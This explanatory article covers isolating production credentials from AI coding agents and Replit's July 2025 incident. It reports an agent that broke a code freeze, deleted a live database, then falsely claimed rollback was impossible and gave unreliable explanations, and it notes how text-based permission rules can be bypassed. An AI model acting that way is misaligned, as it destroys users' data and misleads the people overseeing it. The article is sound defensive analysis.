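# Separating development from production credentials for AI coding agents

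## What do development, production and credentials mean for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and also runs commands, edits files and calls online services to finish a task. Most of those services require a credential, which is a password, key, token or login session that they accept as proof of authority. Separating development from production credentials means arranging the agent's work so that no credential it holds while building and testing software can alter the live system that customers use.

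Separating development from production credentials is an older practice than using coding agents, since human programmers also delete things by mistake. It drew wide attention in July 2025, when an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database during development work.

### A booking application

As an example, suppose a small physiotherapy clinic has a website where patients book appointments. The website consists of a program and a database with two tables: `patients`, with names and phone numbers, and `appointments`, with a time, a patient and a therapist. The owner built the site with a coding agent and still uses one to change it. One outside company hosts the site and its database, and another sends the reminder emails.

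The production environment is the copy that patients use. If its database rows vanish, patients turn up for appointments that the clinic has no record of. The development environment is a second copy on the owner's laptop, with the same code and its own database of a dozen invented patients. If that database is wiped, the owner loses only a few minutes of work. A careful owner might add a staging environment, which resembles production as closely as possible, and try each release there first. In the blog post *Config*, the programmer schneems (2017) explains that staging lets testers exercise the whole application without fear of emailing thousands of users or triggering real card payments.

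All of these copies run the same code but differ in their configuration. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, a guideline for building web applications, defines configuration as everything likely to vary between deploys (running copies of the application), including database addresses and credentials for outside services. It recommends keeping these settings in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. *Configuration and Config Vars*, from the hosting company Heroku, gives the same advice and notes that staging and production may use different file storage and so need different credentials for it.

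Under this arrangement, the copy that a command changes can depend on a value that isn't in the command. Suppose the owner asks the agent to remove an unused `fax` column from `patients`. The agent writes and runs a schema migration, a small script that changes the structure of a database. The same command removes the column from a dozen invented rows if the development value is set, but deletes the column and its contents from every real patient's row if the production value is set.

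A staging environment can also end up with production credentials. As schneems describes, developers may have staging load production's own settings file so that it behaves exactly like production, and that file may also hold credentials.

### Connection strings, roles and tokens

The value that decides where the migration lands is usually a connection string, one line of text with everything a program needs to log in to a database. The clinic's development copy might use this one:

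`postgresql://booking_dev:opensesame@localhost:5432/booking_dev`

According to Prisma, a maker of database tools, a database connection URL lists, from left to right, the type of database, user name, password, machine, port and database name. Many applications keep this URL in an environment variable called `DATABASE_URL`, so a variable that sounds like it holds only an address often contains a password.

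The user name in the string belongs to a database role, an account with its own list of permitted operations. *Database Roles and Privileges*, part of the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, describes a role as either a user or a group of users, and explains that one role can be a member of another and use its privileges. So `booking_dev` may be able to do more than its own list permits. If somebody once made it a member of `booking_admin` to get past an error message, it has the administrator's powers too.

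Online services mostly use API tokens instead, which are long strings of characters that a program sends with each request. These tokens fit well with Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a capability in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as an unforgeable ticket that counts as incontestable proof that whoever presents it has authority over the object it names. If an agent sends the owner's token, the service accepts the request with the owner's authority and generally has no way to tell that a model composed it.

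### How a session comes to hold credentials

A coding agent can get a production password without anyone deliberately giving it one, most simply by inheriting it. A program started from a terminal normally receives the terminal's environment variables and passes them to the commands it runs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting that controls which variables those commands receive. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes an automatic filter on variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. Codex passes on everything else by default, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*. The filter therefore lets `DATABASE_URL` through, even if it contains the password to the production database. It also removes `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so tools that need that credential fail with an authentication error that doesn't indicate the cause.

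An agent can also find credentials in files. Many projects keep their settings in a file called `.env`, and according to The Twelve-Factor App, configuration files tend to be scattered across different places and formats. An agent can search all of them in seconds, and it may also be able to read files outside the project folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the shell commands the agent runs. In October 2026 Anthropic documented the sandbox as off by default. Even with it on, commands could by default read almost the entire computer, including credential files, because Claude Code had no built-in list of credentials to block and users had to list their own.

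An agent can also use a developer's login without seeing the token, by running a command-line tool that is already signed in. A developer who has signed in to GitHub, Google Cloud or Amazon's cloud from a terminal typically has a login stored somewhere in the home directory, and the tool uses it without asking again. On macOS, some of these tools can fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's documented fix is to exempt them from the sandbox, after which they run with the user's full access and their stored credentials.

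Connected tool servers work similarly. These helper programs, often built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, give an agent ready-made operations such as running a database query. The server has already logged in, so the agent's session needs no password. Local MCP servers also run outside Claude Code's sandbox, with the user's full access.

### Being told not to act and being unable to act

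The clinic's owner could write "never touch the production database" in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of every conversation. The model may well comply, but Anthropic describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration". The instruction influences what the model tries without restricting what the session can do.

Permissions, by contrast, are enforced outside the model. Suppose the agent sends PostgreSQL a command to delete every row in `appointments`. The server checks whether the role that logged in may delete from that table. If not, it returns an error and the rows remain. The check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so the agent gets the same error whether it misread the request, followed malicious text on a web page, or concluded that it was connected to the development copy.

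Rules that the agent's own software enforces fall between the two. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code applies its allow and deny rules itself, so the model can't override them. That makes them much stronger than a line in `CLAUDE.md`. But for shell commands, the rules check the text of the command, and differently written commands can have the same effect. A rule against reading `.env` stops the built-in file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. A rule that approves anything starting with `devbox run`, meant for a harmless tool, also approves whatever command follows those two words, including `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and their contents without asking for confirmation.

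The sandbox is stronger because the operating system enforces it on the running process, however the command is written. But it covers only shell commands, and Anthropic warns that it is not a complete isolation boundary.

The database server is well placed to check queries because every query, from any script or tool, must pass through it to reach the rows. The hosting company can still delete the whole database without sending a query, so its tokens need a separate check.

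### Least privilege, and a test for separation

The standard principle for limiting an agent's credentials is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder named in the same 1975 paper. It says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which suits coding agents well because an agent with no hostile intent can still drop the wrong table.

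They also argued that access should be denied by default and granted only by explicit permission. People quickly notice a mistake in a system of permissions because it tends to lock somebody out, but a mistake in a system of exclusions tends to let somebody in and can go unnoticed for a long time. The name filter in Codex is a system of exclusions, and it misses names like `DATABASE_URL`.

Least privilege is a matter of degree, and for separation it helps to have a test with a yes or no answer. For each credential c that the session can read, let A(c) be the set of actions that a service will accept from whoever presents c. Let R be the union of these sets:

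R = A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ … ∪ A(cₙ)

**Separation holds if R contains no action that changes production.**

Suppose the agent on the owner's laptop can read three credentials.

| Credential | Where it is | What it allows | Changes production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection string for `booking_dev` | `.env` in the project | Any change to the development database | No |
| Test key for the email service | `.env` in the project | Sending reminders to a dummy inbox | No |
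| Login of the hosting company's command-line tool | A file in the home directory | Anything in the clinic's hosting account, including deleting the production database | Yes |

The session fails because R is a union, which means one bad credential is enough. The result is the same even if the owner only asked for a new button colour and `CLAUDE.md` includes an instruction not to touch production. Without the hosting login, the same session would pass, even though the agent could still destroy the whole development database.

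Some credentials lead to others. For example, a hosting login might not be able to delete anything but could still display the production site's settings, including the production connection string. The session could then print that string with one command, and everything the string allows would join R. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same difficulty in determining whether a user could get at a file. One has to check whether the user has access, then whether the user can change who has access, then whether the user can change who may change that, and so on. Similarly, one has to keep adding to R what each credential can fetch or create until nothing new turns up.

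Hiding a credential's value doesn't always shrink R. Claude Code can show sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token, while a proxy (a program that relays the traffic) substitutes the real token in outgoing requests. This protects the token from theft, but requests to approved hosts still succeed, so under the test the placeholder counts as a credential with the real token's powers at those hosts. An open connection to a tool server counts in the same way.

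A proxy can also restrict which requests get through. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this setup in the web version of Claude Code. The session holds only a limited credential for a proxy, which checks each exchange with the code repository before attaching the real token. For example, the proxy checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. R then includes only what the proxy lets through, which is less than the real token would allow.

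The test is arguably too strict. It ignores how likely an action is and how easily somebody could undo it, so restarting the clinic's website counts against a session just as deleting every patient record does. Many ordinary developers' laptops would probably fail. The test also doesn't cover reading, so a credential that can only read patients' phone numbers passes, even though that access could raise privacy concerns. An advantage is that the owner can work out R in advance from lists of permissions, without predicting what a model will do.

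### Separate databases, separate credentials, separate authority

People often call development and production "separate" when they mean only that there are two databases. Having two databases protects the patients' data from a migration that wrecks the development copy, but it doesn't restrict who can reach either one. If the owner gave both the same user name and password, the agent can switch from one to the other by changing only the machine name (and perhaps the database name) in the connection string.

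Separate credentials close that gap because production rejects the password for `booking_dev`. They help only if the session can't read the production password. If the project folder contains both `.env` and `.env.production`, the agent can read both sets of credentials.

Authority to administer the databases is a separate kind of authority, and it is easy to overlook because nobody uses it day to day. It is the power to create and delete databases, reset their passwords and issue new credentials. At the clinic, the hosting account has this power over the production database, and would have it over the development database too if the owner moved that to the same company. Anyone with the account's login can reset the production password and then log in to the database, or delete the database without logging in to it. So even if the owner has given the two databases different passwords and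 kept the production password off the laptop, the agent can delete the patients' data as long as the hosting tool on that laptop is still logged in.

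## Why did vibe-coding platforms let agents work on live databases?

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to a coding agent, often without reading the code. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it on Replit in July 2025 and posted about it almost daily. He wanted a web front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

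The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post of 17 July in which a delighted user called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he didn't mind. A day later he reported that the agent had deleted his production database.

### The deletion and the recovery

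Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was under orders to change nothing. A file of standing instructions called `replit.md` also required it to show each proposed change and get explicit permission before making it, according to heise's news report *Artificial intelligence*. Both the freeze and the file were only text that the model read, like the clinic owner's line in `CLAUDE.md`. The freeze didn't change the agent's database login, which still worked as before. Lemkin concluded that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. On 20 July he wrote that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted that complaint.

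After the deletion, the agent wrongly claimed that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database because the agent had destroyed every version. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. TechTarget quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That would explain why the agent didn't know the right answer, but not why it confidently gave a wrong one. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. The claim persisted in some coverage after the recovery. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* said the deletion happened "without warning or rollback".

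The lasting damage seems to have been fairly small. SaaStr says it recovered the deleted data, which it lists as 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Those counts may not be exact, because they first appeared in the agent's own output, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. According to heise, Lemkin said that the data was real but the application was a demo. The same report puts his loss at around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he spent on the project before the deletion, and it is hard to see how he lost all of it when the data was restored. He also complained about a separate error, in which the agent created 4,000 records of fictional people.

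Much of the coverage dwelt on the agent's explanations. It wrote that it had "panicked" and had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", and when Lemkin asked it to rate the severity, it answered 95 out of 100. These were replies to an angry customer, and a language model asked for its reasons will usually generate something plausible, whether or not that matches what produced the action. There is no good reason to trust the agent's claim that it panicked more than its other statements, some of which were plainly wrong. It wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days, and its claim about rollback was also false.

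One detail in the output is more useful because it names a command. According to heise, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` after seeing that the database appeared empty. A command with that name could well delete data, as explained below. But if the database already looked empty, either something had emptied it earlier, in which case this command wasn't the original cause, or the agent had misread a query. We can't tell which from the agent's text, but Replit's own records of the commands and their results could settle it.

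In a reply on 20 July, which NDTV reproduces, Masad confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He called this unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". He said Replit had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases over the weekend, and was working on staging environments and a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

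Most of the public argument was about the agent's disobedience. In his reply, Masad treated the deletion mainly as a platform fault, because an agent doing development work could reach production data at all. SaaStr took a similar view, calling the shared database "the biggest issue". It wrote that it was partly to blame because nobody there had imagined that the preview and development databases would be the same.

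### One database for everything

Heise reports that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production when the incident happened. Soon afterwards, Replit announced a change to this setup in a post titled *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*. In the opening lines, carried by PulseAugur, Replit said it had used "a single database for both development and live customer data" and acknowledged that this made it hard to test and release updates safely.

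If the physiotherapy clinic had built its booking site on Replit in early 2025, the preview in the owner's workspace and the published site that patients use would both have read and written the same `patients` table. The agent would have needed a database login to build anything, and the only database was the live one. Every session from the day of publication would therefore have failed the test for separation, even if the owner had left no stray passwords.

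*Looking at How Replit Agent Handles Databases* (Harrison, 2024) shows how the agent worked day to day. Neon, the company that hosted Replit's databases, published the tutorial in November 2024. Harrison asks the agent for a to-do list, and the agent creates a database and builds the program around it. He then asks for an optional due date on each task. The agent adds a `due_date` field to the code's description of the tasks table, writes a migration that adds the matching column, applies it to the database and updates the web page. Harrison only has to try the new feature and confirm that it works. That is a reasonable way to build a to-do list with nobody else's data in it, and the tutorial ends before the app is published. Once the app was published on the single-database design, the same request would have altered a table of customers' tasks before anyone had tried the feature.

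Users had noticed the problem before the split. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a newcomer to programming who had built an application with the agent and published it asked whether the next update would overwrite the live data. Another user replied that separate databases would be ideal but Replit didn't directly allow them. The newcomer then noticed that anyone who signed up in the development copy also appeared in the production data, and realised there was only one database.

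The reply suggested two ways around this. The first was to keep production tables in their own PostgreSQL schema (a named group of tables within a database). That would have stopped test sign-ups from mixing with real ones, but the agent's login would still have had access to both groups of tables unless somebody also created a second database role with fewer permissions. The second was to open a separate Neon account and give the published application that database's connection string. This could have kept test and production data properly separate as long as the agent never saw the new string, but it meant creating migrations for the second database. The user who suggested it hadn't tried it. A later poster who tried to follow the advice reported that the agent had "big issues" setting it up, and wondered whether it should have been done at the very start.

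By mid-2025, anyone who read Replit's own forum could see the hazard, and the usual remedy was decades old, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the design very well.

### Why a platform would build it this way

Replit has given one reason. The rest are inferences from the tools, the customers and the business, and some are better supported than others.

The documented reason is that changes didn't need a migration to production. In *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, an engineering post on the company's blog, Thom writes that changes were simpler to make when there was a single shared database, although deployments could go wrong.

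Using a single live database avoided a lot of work. With separate development and production databases, somebody has to repeat every structural change on production, which holds data that the development copy doesn't. Suppose the clinic's owner asks for phone numbers to become compulsory. The change works in development, where a dozen invented patients all have phone numbers, then fails in production because a real patient never gave one. Renaming a column can even erase data. If the agent renames `phone` to `mobile` in development, a program that compares the two databases finds one column missing and one new column, and can't tell whether to rename the old column or to delete it and create an empty one. Deleting it erases every patient's number. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, the migration generator in Drizzle Kit, a tool for managing database structure, stops in such cases and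 asks the person running it what they meant. Somebody who doesn't know what a column is would struggle to answer.

When the preview and production share a single database, a database change that works in the preview has already been made in production. There is nothing to migrate at release, so nobody has to answer a question about it then.

Neon, a database supplier, describes the same difficulty. Its customers had repeatedly asked how to move changes to production "without maintaining multiple disconnected databases or complex migration pipelines", and it lists Replit among the platforms that needed to do this across hundreds or thousands of environments. Neon was selling a solution, so it had some interest in making the problem sound hard. But Replit's announcement supports Neon's account. The first version of the split left automatic handling of migration conflicts for later, which suggests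 that this part was difficult.

**With a single database, the application went live with its data already in it.** Early in his experiment, Lemkin praised being able to build, test and push to production "all in one seamless flow", and called clicking the Deploy button a "pure dopamine hit". The single database helped with this. If the clinic's owner had entered the therapists' names and working hours while trying out the site, those details would have been on the published site too. Some users missed the single database once it was gone, and one asked for a way to return to it in *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*.

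We can document that customers liked the convenience, but we can only infer that Replit kept one database to provide it. That inference fits what the company was trying to do. Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, a summary of an interview with Masad, describes his aim as making coding simple enough for anyone, from 12-year-olds in India to office workers in the United States. Replit also had a commercial motive. *Execution Layer Drives Replit Retention*, by the research firm Sacra, argues that customers without technical training need a database, user logins, hosting and deployment to work inside one product, and that Replit built deployment early to stop customers from moving to the large cloud companies. A beginner who has to choose between two databases and then repair a failed migration has a reason to give up.

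**Many customers didn't know about the distinction between development and production.** There is good evidence that they were confused. A reply in another Replit forum thread, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, says that managing the two is "second nature" to experienced programmers, but that people without that background need much more help than they were getting.

The newcomer in the earlier thread discovered that there was only one database when test users appeared among real ones. SaaStr's account implies that Lemkin already knew about separate databases and assumed that Replit had them. That was a reasonable assumption for someone who had run software companies, but he was no safer than the newcomer.

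Customers' ignorance can explain why few of them demanded a split between development and production before they had live data to lose, but not why Replit's engineers, who knew the distinction well, didn't make separation the default. If anything, a platform has more reason to build in the protection when its customers can't protect themselves.

**A second database costs money.** This reason is guesswork. A platform that creates a database for every application would need twice as many, and most applications made on a whim probably never get any users. But the expense was largely avoidable. Harrison describes the databases that Neon supplied as serverless and scaling on demand, and an idle database of that kind usually costs little. Replit could also have waited to create the second database until an application needed it, as it does now by creating the production database when the customer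 publishes. Engineering time looks like a much bigger obstacle than the hosting bill.

**The tools were designed for careful human users.** Drizzle Kit can change a database in two ways. The slower way is to write a migration file, which somebody can read before applying it. The faster way, `push`, changes the database directly to match the code, without creating a migration file. The guide that Mintlify hosts recommends `push` for rapid prototyping and local development, but tells users to always use migrations in production.

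That advice is sound in a conventional setup, where a developer who runs `push` on a laptop changes the laptop's database. If the code no longer mentions the `appointments` table, `push` can drop the table, and the developer loses some test data. The tool's `--strict` option always asks for confirmation, while `--force` approves every statement that would lose data. Both suit a person who knows which database the command will change and has a moment to think about it. An agent can easily add `--force`, particularly when a confirmation prompt is keeping it from finishing a task.

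The command in Lemkin's case, `npm run db:push`, was probably a shortcut for Drizzle's `push`, since projects commonly give the shortcut that name. The agent's output is the only evidence that the command ran. If it did run `push`, the agent used a tool documented for development on a database that was also production. A single database is harmless in a prototype, but using this tool on it became dangerous once it held real data.

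Replit may simply have adopted the habits of its tools. This is an inference, but it fits well with the documented reason, which is that letting the agent change the database directly was the fastest way to build. Proper migrations would have slowed the agent down and required engineering work that Replit hadn't yet done. Direct changes were also the right choice for an application with no users, so the design would have looked like a good decision for a long time.

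### Bolt, Lovable and the rest

Replit's reasons may not apply to its competitors, because some built their products differently. Replit supplied the database itself, while Sacra describes Bolt, another tool that builds applications from descriptions, as relying on outside services for key parts of the backend (the part of an application that runs on a server and stores its data).

Before the split, Replit decided how many databases there were, and it provided one. When a builder connects to an outside database company, the customer decides how many to set up and which login to give the builder. A customer who creates one database, connects the builder to it and publishes the result has recreated Replit's old arrangement. A customer who understands the risk can create two, but beginners would presumably tend to create one, for the same reasons that applied on Replit. This is a deduction from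 the architecture, and it doesn't establish what Bolt's agent could reach in any particular application.

Outside databases also make it harder for a platform to correct the fault for all its customers at once. Replit could announce that it would move existing applications to separate databases without their owners having to do anything. A platform that doesn't run the database would need the customer or the database company to create a second one.

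SaaStr claims that "platforms like Lovable, Cursor, and others" still faced fundamental problems of security and reliability after Replit's changes. That may well be true, but the article doesn't describe how Lovable or Cursor connected its agent to a database. It also groups together quite different products, since Cursor is a code editor that programmers use on their own projects with whatever credentials they have. There is therefore strong evidence that Replit itself put agents on live databases by default, but little evidence that the other platforms did.

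### When a prototype becomes production

A prototype can reasonably use a single database. While the clinic's owner is still trying out designs and all the patient records are made up, a second database would add a step to every change without protecting any real data. Drizzle's guide makes the same allowance when it recommends `push` for prototypes. The Stack made a similar argument about Lemkin's project, saying that "production" was a rather grand word for what was clearly a quickly made pet project.

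The Stack has a point. Lemkin's database held real data, though it isn't clear how many people relied on it. But the defence is hard to reconcile with how Replit sold its product. According to The Register, the company billed itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills whose software had saved his company $145,000. Software that saves a company that much money is in production. Replit was offering customers a way to turn a prototype into a working business tool, but they used the same database for both.

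The bigger difficulty is that nothing marks when the defence stops applying. Suppose the clinic's owner publishes the site on a Monday to show it to a colleague. On Wednesday the receptionist enters a real patient to see how it looks. The following week a few more patients book online, and by the end of the month the clinic has stopped keeping its paper diary. `DATABASE_URL` doesn't change during that time. The agent starts each session with the same files and login, and a request to tidy up the `patients` table reads the same as it did when the patients were invented.

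It probably makes most sense to draw the line between development and production at the first real record that exists nowhere else, because from then on a deletion can hurt somebody. At the clinic, this happens sometime after the Wednesday, without anyone deciding when.

In the Replit forum thread *Development Database?*, a user describes opening the database panel and finding a new label, "Development Database", above data that users of a published application depended on. The user asked whether this meant it wasn't production data, and if so, where the production database was. The label came from a new system that Replit was introducing, and it was correct in that the agent developed on this database, but the same database was also used for production. After someone explained the label, the user admitted to always feeling a bit nervous when the agent pushed changes to a database with live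 data.

Copying an application can produce the same result. Replit lets users make their own version of someone else's project, called a remix. Its documentation tells owners how to check whether a published remix still uses the original application's development database. If the two applications have the same `DATABASE_URL` value, they share a database. The original's owner could then be experimenting on what looks like a development database while a stranger's customers depend on it.

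Publication is the only event in this process that a platform can reliably detect, so it is the natural time to create a separate production database. But users may load real data before then. The clinic's owner might import a spreadsheet of 800 real patients weeks before publishing the site, because a booking page is easier to judge with realistic names in it. Those records would be in the development database, where the agent can change anything, and if the owner has since deleted the spreadsheet, there would be no other copy. SaaStr states that under Replit's new system Lemkin's executive records would have stayed isolated from the agent. That is true only if he had published the application and the records were in its production database. The agent could still have deleted any real contacts he had loaded into the development database.

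## How do automatic development and production splits work?

In an automatic split, the platform creates the development and production databases and decides which one each program connects to, so a customer like the clinic's owner doesn't have to set anything up. Replit launched one in July 2025, shortly after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, and has rebuilt parts of it since.

### One variable name, two values

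If the clinic's owner starts the booking site on Replit today, the platform creates a development database with it. According to *Development and production databases*, Replit's guide to the current system, the platform adds a production database when the owner first publishes the site, provided the development database contains data. The owner can also copy the development rows into production, but this would mix a dozen invented patients with the clinic's real ones, and Replit warns against it unless the rows are safe to use in a live application.

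Both connection strings use the variable name `DATABASE_URL`. The variable holds the development string in the workspace, where the owner and the agent build the site, and the production string in the published application. So if the agent runs `npm run db:push` in its session, it changes the development database.

Leaking the development string is also less dangerous than it used to be. Under Replit's older system, anyone who had the string could log in and change the data. Replit now accepts connections to a development database only from inside the application it belongs to. Neon still hosts the production databases, and their strings still contain a password that Replit tells customers to keep private.

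For most applications, the agent can also view production data through a read replica, a continuously updated copy of a database that accepts queries but no changes. If the agent sends the replica a command to delete every row in `appointments`, the command fails, even if the agent has mistaken production data for test data. A booking made a few seconds ago may not have reached the replica yet.

| Who connects | To which database | What they can change |
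|---|---|---|
| The agent, while building | Development | Tables and rows |
| The agent, looking up live data | Read replica of production | Nothing |
| The published application | Production | Rows, as patients book and cancel |
| The owner, in the Database tool | Production | Rows, after turning on "Enable Editing" |
| Replit's publishing process | Production | Structure, after the owner approves |

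Replit says the agent can't modify the production database. If that's true, a session passes the test for separation as long as it can't obtain the production string or another login that leads to it. The evidence is Replit's description of its own product, but the design is sensible and doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The owner can still defeat the split by accident. Replit's publishing settings display the production connection string, and an owner who pastes it into the chat for help with a connection error gives the session the live password. The user name in Replit's sample string is `neondb_owner`, so the login presumably has full control of the database.

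Variable names can also be misleading. `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` may be set to `production` even in the workspace, because it describes Replit's own platform. An agent or owner who checks it to find out which database is in use can get the wrong answer.

### What happens when the owner publishes

The agent can alter the development database any number of times, but no changes reach production until the owner publishes. At that point, Replit compares the structures of the two databases. Thom says it uses an adapted version of drizzle-kit, the tool that provides the `push` command.

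Publishing normally copies only the database's structure to production, not its rows. Neon explains that two databases that have changed independently can't be safely merged the way programmers merge code. A merge would have to keep the real bookings that exist only in production and leave out the invented patients in development.

From the comparison, drizzle-kit generates the SQL statements that would give production the same structure as development. Replit tests these on a temporary copy of production, made with Neon's database branching (a quick way of copying that shares unchanged storage with the original). Replit warns the owner about any change that could remove data. The owner can then preview the new version of the site running on the migrated copy and try booking an appointment as a patient would. Replit changes the production database only after the owner approves, and the site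 may go down briefly during the change.

Testing on a copy of production addresses one difficulty of having two databases. If the owner makes phone numbers compulsory, for example, the migration fails on the copy because the copy includes the real patient who never gave one. The owner then learns about the problem before it affects the live site.

According to Replit, publishing transfers a database's tables, columns, indexes, constraints, views and row-level security policies, but not its functions, triggers or grants of permission. Suppose the agent prevents double bookings with a trigger, a small routine that the database runs whenever somebody adds an appointment. In development, the database rejects a second booking for ten o'clock, but the published site accepts it because publishing didn't transfer the trigger. The preview would accept it too, so the owner could discover the fault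 there, but only by trying to double-book.

The two databases also differ in their storage limits, environment variables and connection behaviour, according to Replit's *Production Databases*, an earlier version of the guide. For example, code that requires an encrypted connection works in production but fails in development, so Replit recommends having the code check which environment it is in. In the forum thread *Blocker*, a user reports that development had version 3.5 of PostGIS, an extension for storing locations, while production had version 3.3. The generated migration tried to alter a table belonging to the extension and failed. Every later attempt to publish offered a choice between overwriting production and cancelling.

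The comparison can also fail. A user in *Failed to check for database diff* describes it crashing on a project with 993 production tables. Suspecting the number of tables was the cause, the user dropped 363 of them from production, which didn't help, and later brought the total back up to 989. If the account is accurate, the crash itself only blocked publication and didn't harm the data, but it led the user to delete hundreds of live tables by hand.

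### Why Replit compares structures instead of asking the agent

Replit chose a deterministic method for release migrations instead of having the agent write them, so the same two database structures always produce the same statements. In Harrison's 2024 tutorial, the agent wrote a migration when it added due dates to a to-do list.

Thom gives two sound reasons. One is that the agent can experiment freely, because Replit works out the differences only at deployment. If the agent adds a `fax` column on Monday, removes it on Tuesday and tries three names for a `notes` column on Wednesday, production needs only the end result. A history of every experiment would be longer, with more steps that could fail.

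The other reason is that comparing two PostgreSQL databases works the same way whatever language the application uses. Python and JavaScript applications typically use different migration tools with different file formats, and an agent may build in either language.

A third reason is probably that a migration written by the agent would be only as good as the model's account of its own work, which may be wrong or incomplete if the session has lasted for days or the owner has edited a table by hand. In July 2025 the agent confidently gave Lemkin false information about what Replit could restore, and a mistake about the structure of the production database could do more damage. A comparison starts from the databases as they are, and Replit's engineers can test the program that performs it in advance.

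The comparison uses only the two end states, so it discards everything the agent knew about the purpose of a change. This disadvantage matters most when existing data has to change along with the structure.

In the forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a programmer with decades of database experience wanted to turn a text column containing live data into an enum, a column that accepts only values from a fixed list. Normally this calls for a script that converts the old values and changes the column together. Makerkit's *Database Migrations*, a guide for web developers, includes a similar script for a different type change. It adds a second column, copies every value into it in the new format, drops the old column and gives the new one the old name. A comparison of the database's structure before and after would show only that the column's type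 had changed. The programmer could see no way to run such a script as part of publishing on Replit and expected the release to break the data.

Replit offers a console for running SQL on production by hand, but describes this as an unsupported method with limited help available. A customer who needs a data conversion therefore has to bypass the process meant to make releases safe.

### A renamed column

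Renaming a column is the clearest case of the same weakness. Suppose the clinic has 800 real patients, and the owner asks the agent to send appointment reminders by text message. The agent decides that `phone` is now a poor name, because the messages need a mobile number, and runs this command on the development database:

`ALTER TABLE patients RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;`

All twelve invented patients keep their numbers. The agent updates the code to use the new name, and the reminders work. The owner, who never asked for the rename and may not know about it, publishes the site ten days later.

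Replit now compares two versions of the `patients` table:

Development = {`id`, `name`, `mobile`}

Production = {`id`, `name`, `phone`}

Two different migrations would make the structures match. The first is the command that the agent used:

`ALTER TABLE patients RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;`

The second removes one column and creates another:

`ALTER TABLE patients DROP COLUMN phone;`
`ALTER TABLE patients ADD COLUMN mobile text;`

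The first leaves production with 800 phone numbers under a new column name, while the second leaves it with 800 empty cells. `patients` has the same three columns either way, so repeating the comparison afterwards wouldn't reveal the missing phone numbers.

The number of possible explanations rises quickly when a release includes several such changes to one table. If two old columns disappear and two new ones appear, there are seven possible explanations. Both old columns may have been dropped (one possibility), one may have become a new column (four), or both may have become new columns (two). With three of each, there are 34.

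According to Drizzle, drizzle-kit asks about renames before writing any SQL. This is because a program that guessed could be wrong. If the agent deleted a text column called `fax` and added one called `email`, a program that assumed the column had been renamed would fill `email` with fax numbers.

That works well for a developer who renamed the column five minutes ago. On Replit, the owner has to answer the question at publication, possibly weeks after the change. Replit tells customers to confirm the rename when prompted during publishing, "or the data is dropped". If the owner instead treats `mobile` as a new column and then approves the migration, Replit deletes the 800 numbers.

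In that case, the agent's change in development has destroyed production data, even though the agent never held a production credential. The session would have passed the test for separation throughout. The publishing process did have a production credential and used it to reproduce the development changes in production.

Replit's old design, a single shared database, would have avoided this particular loss. The agent's rename would have applied to the real patients' records immediately and kept all their numbers, although the published site would have failed until its code was updated to match. The danger comes from reconstructing a change afterward, which is necessary only when there are two databases.

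A single database still wouldn't be the better choice, because it would also have let the agent drop the column, or the whole table, in a second and without warning. With the split, the owner gets a question about the rename and a warning about losing data, and has to approve the result. These protections depend on the owner understanding them. It would arguably be safer to treat unexplained pairs of columns as renames unless the owner says otherwise, since someone can clear fax numbers out of an email column later, but recovering 800 deleted phone numbers requires a backup.

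The owner might not catch the mistake in the preview either. The agent has already changed the code to read `mobile`, so every page loads without an error, but existing patients' phone numbers are blank. The owner would have to open an existing patient's record and notice, and someone testing the new reminders would more naturally create a new patient with a new number. Replit does advise checking in the preview that existing data has moved correctly and that new fields contain the expected values.

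If the owner notices after publishing, a backup may still exist. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for the production database, but a restore affects the whole database and can replace newer data. An owner who discovers the blank numbers on the fourth day can restore the database and lose four days of bookings, or find somebody who can extract the old column from a backup and put it into the current table.

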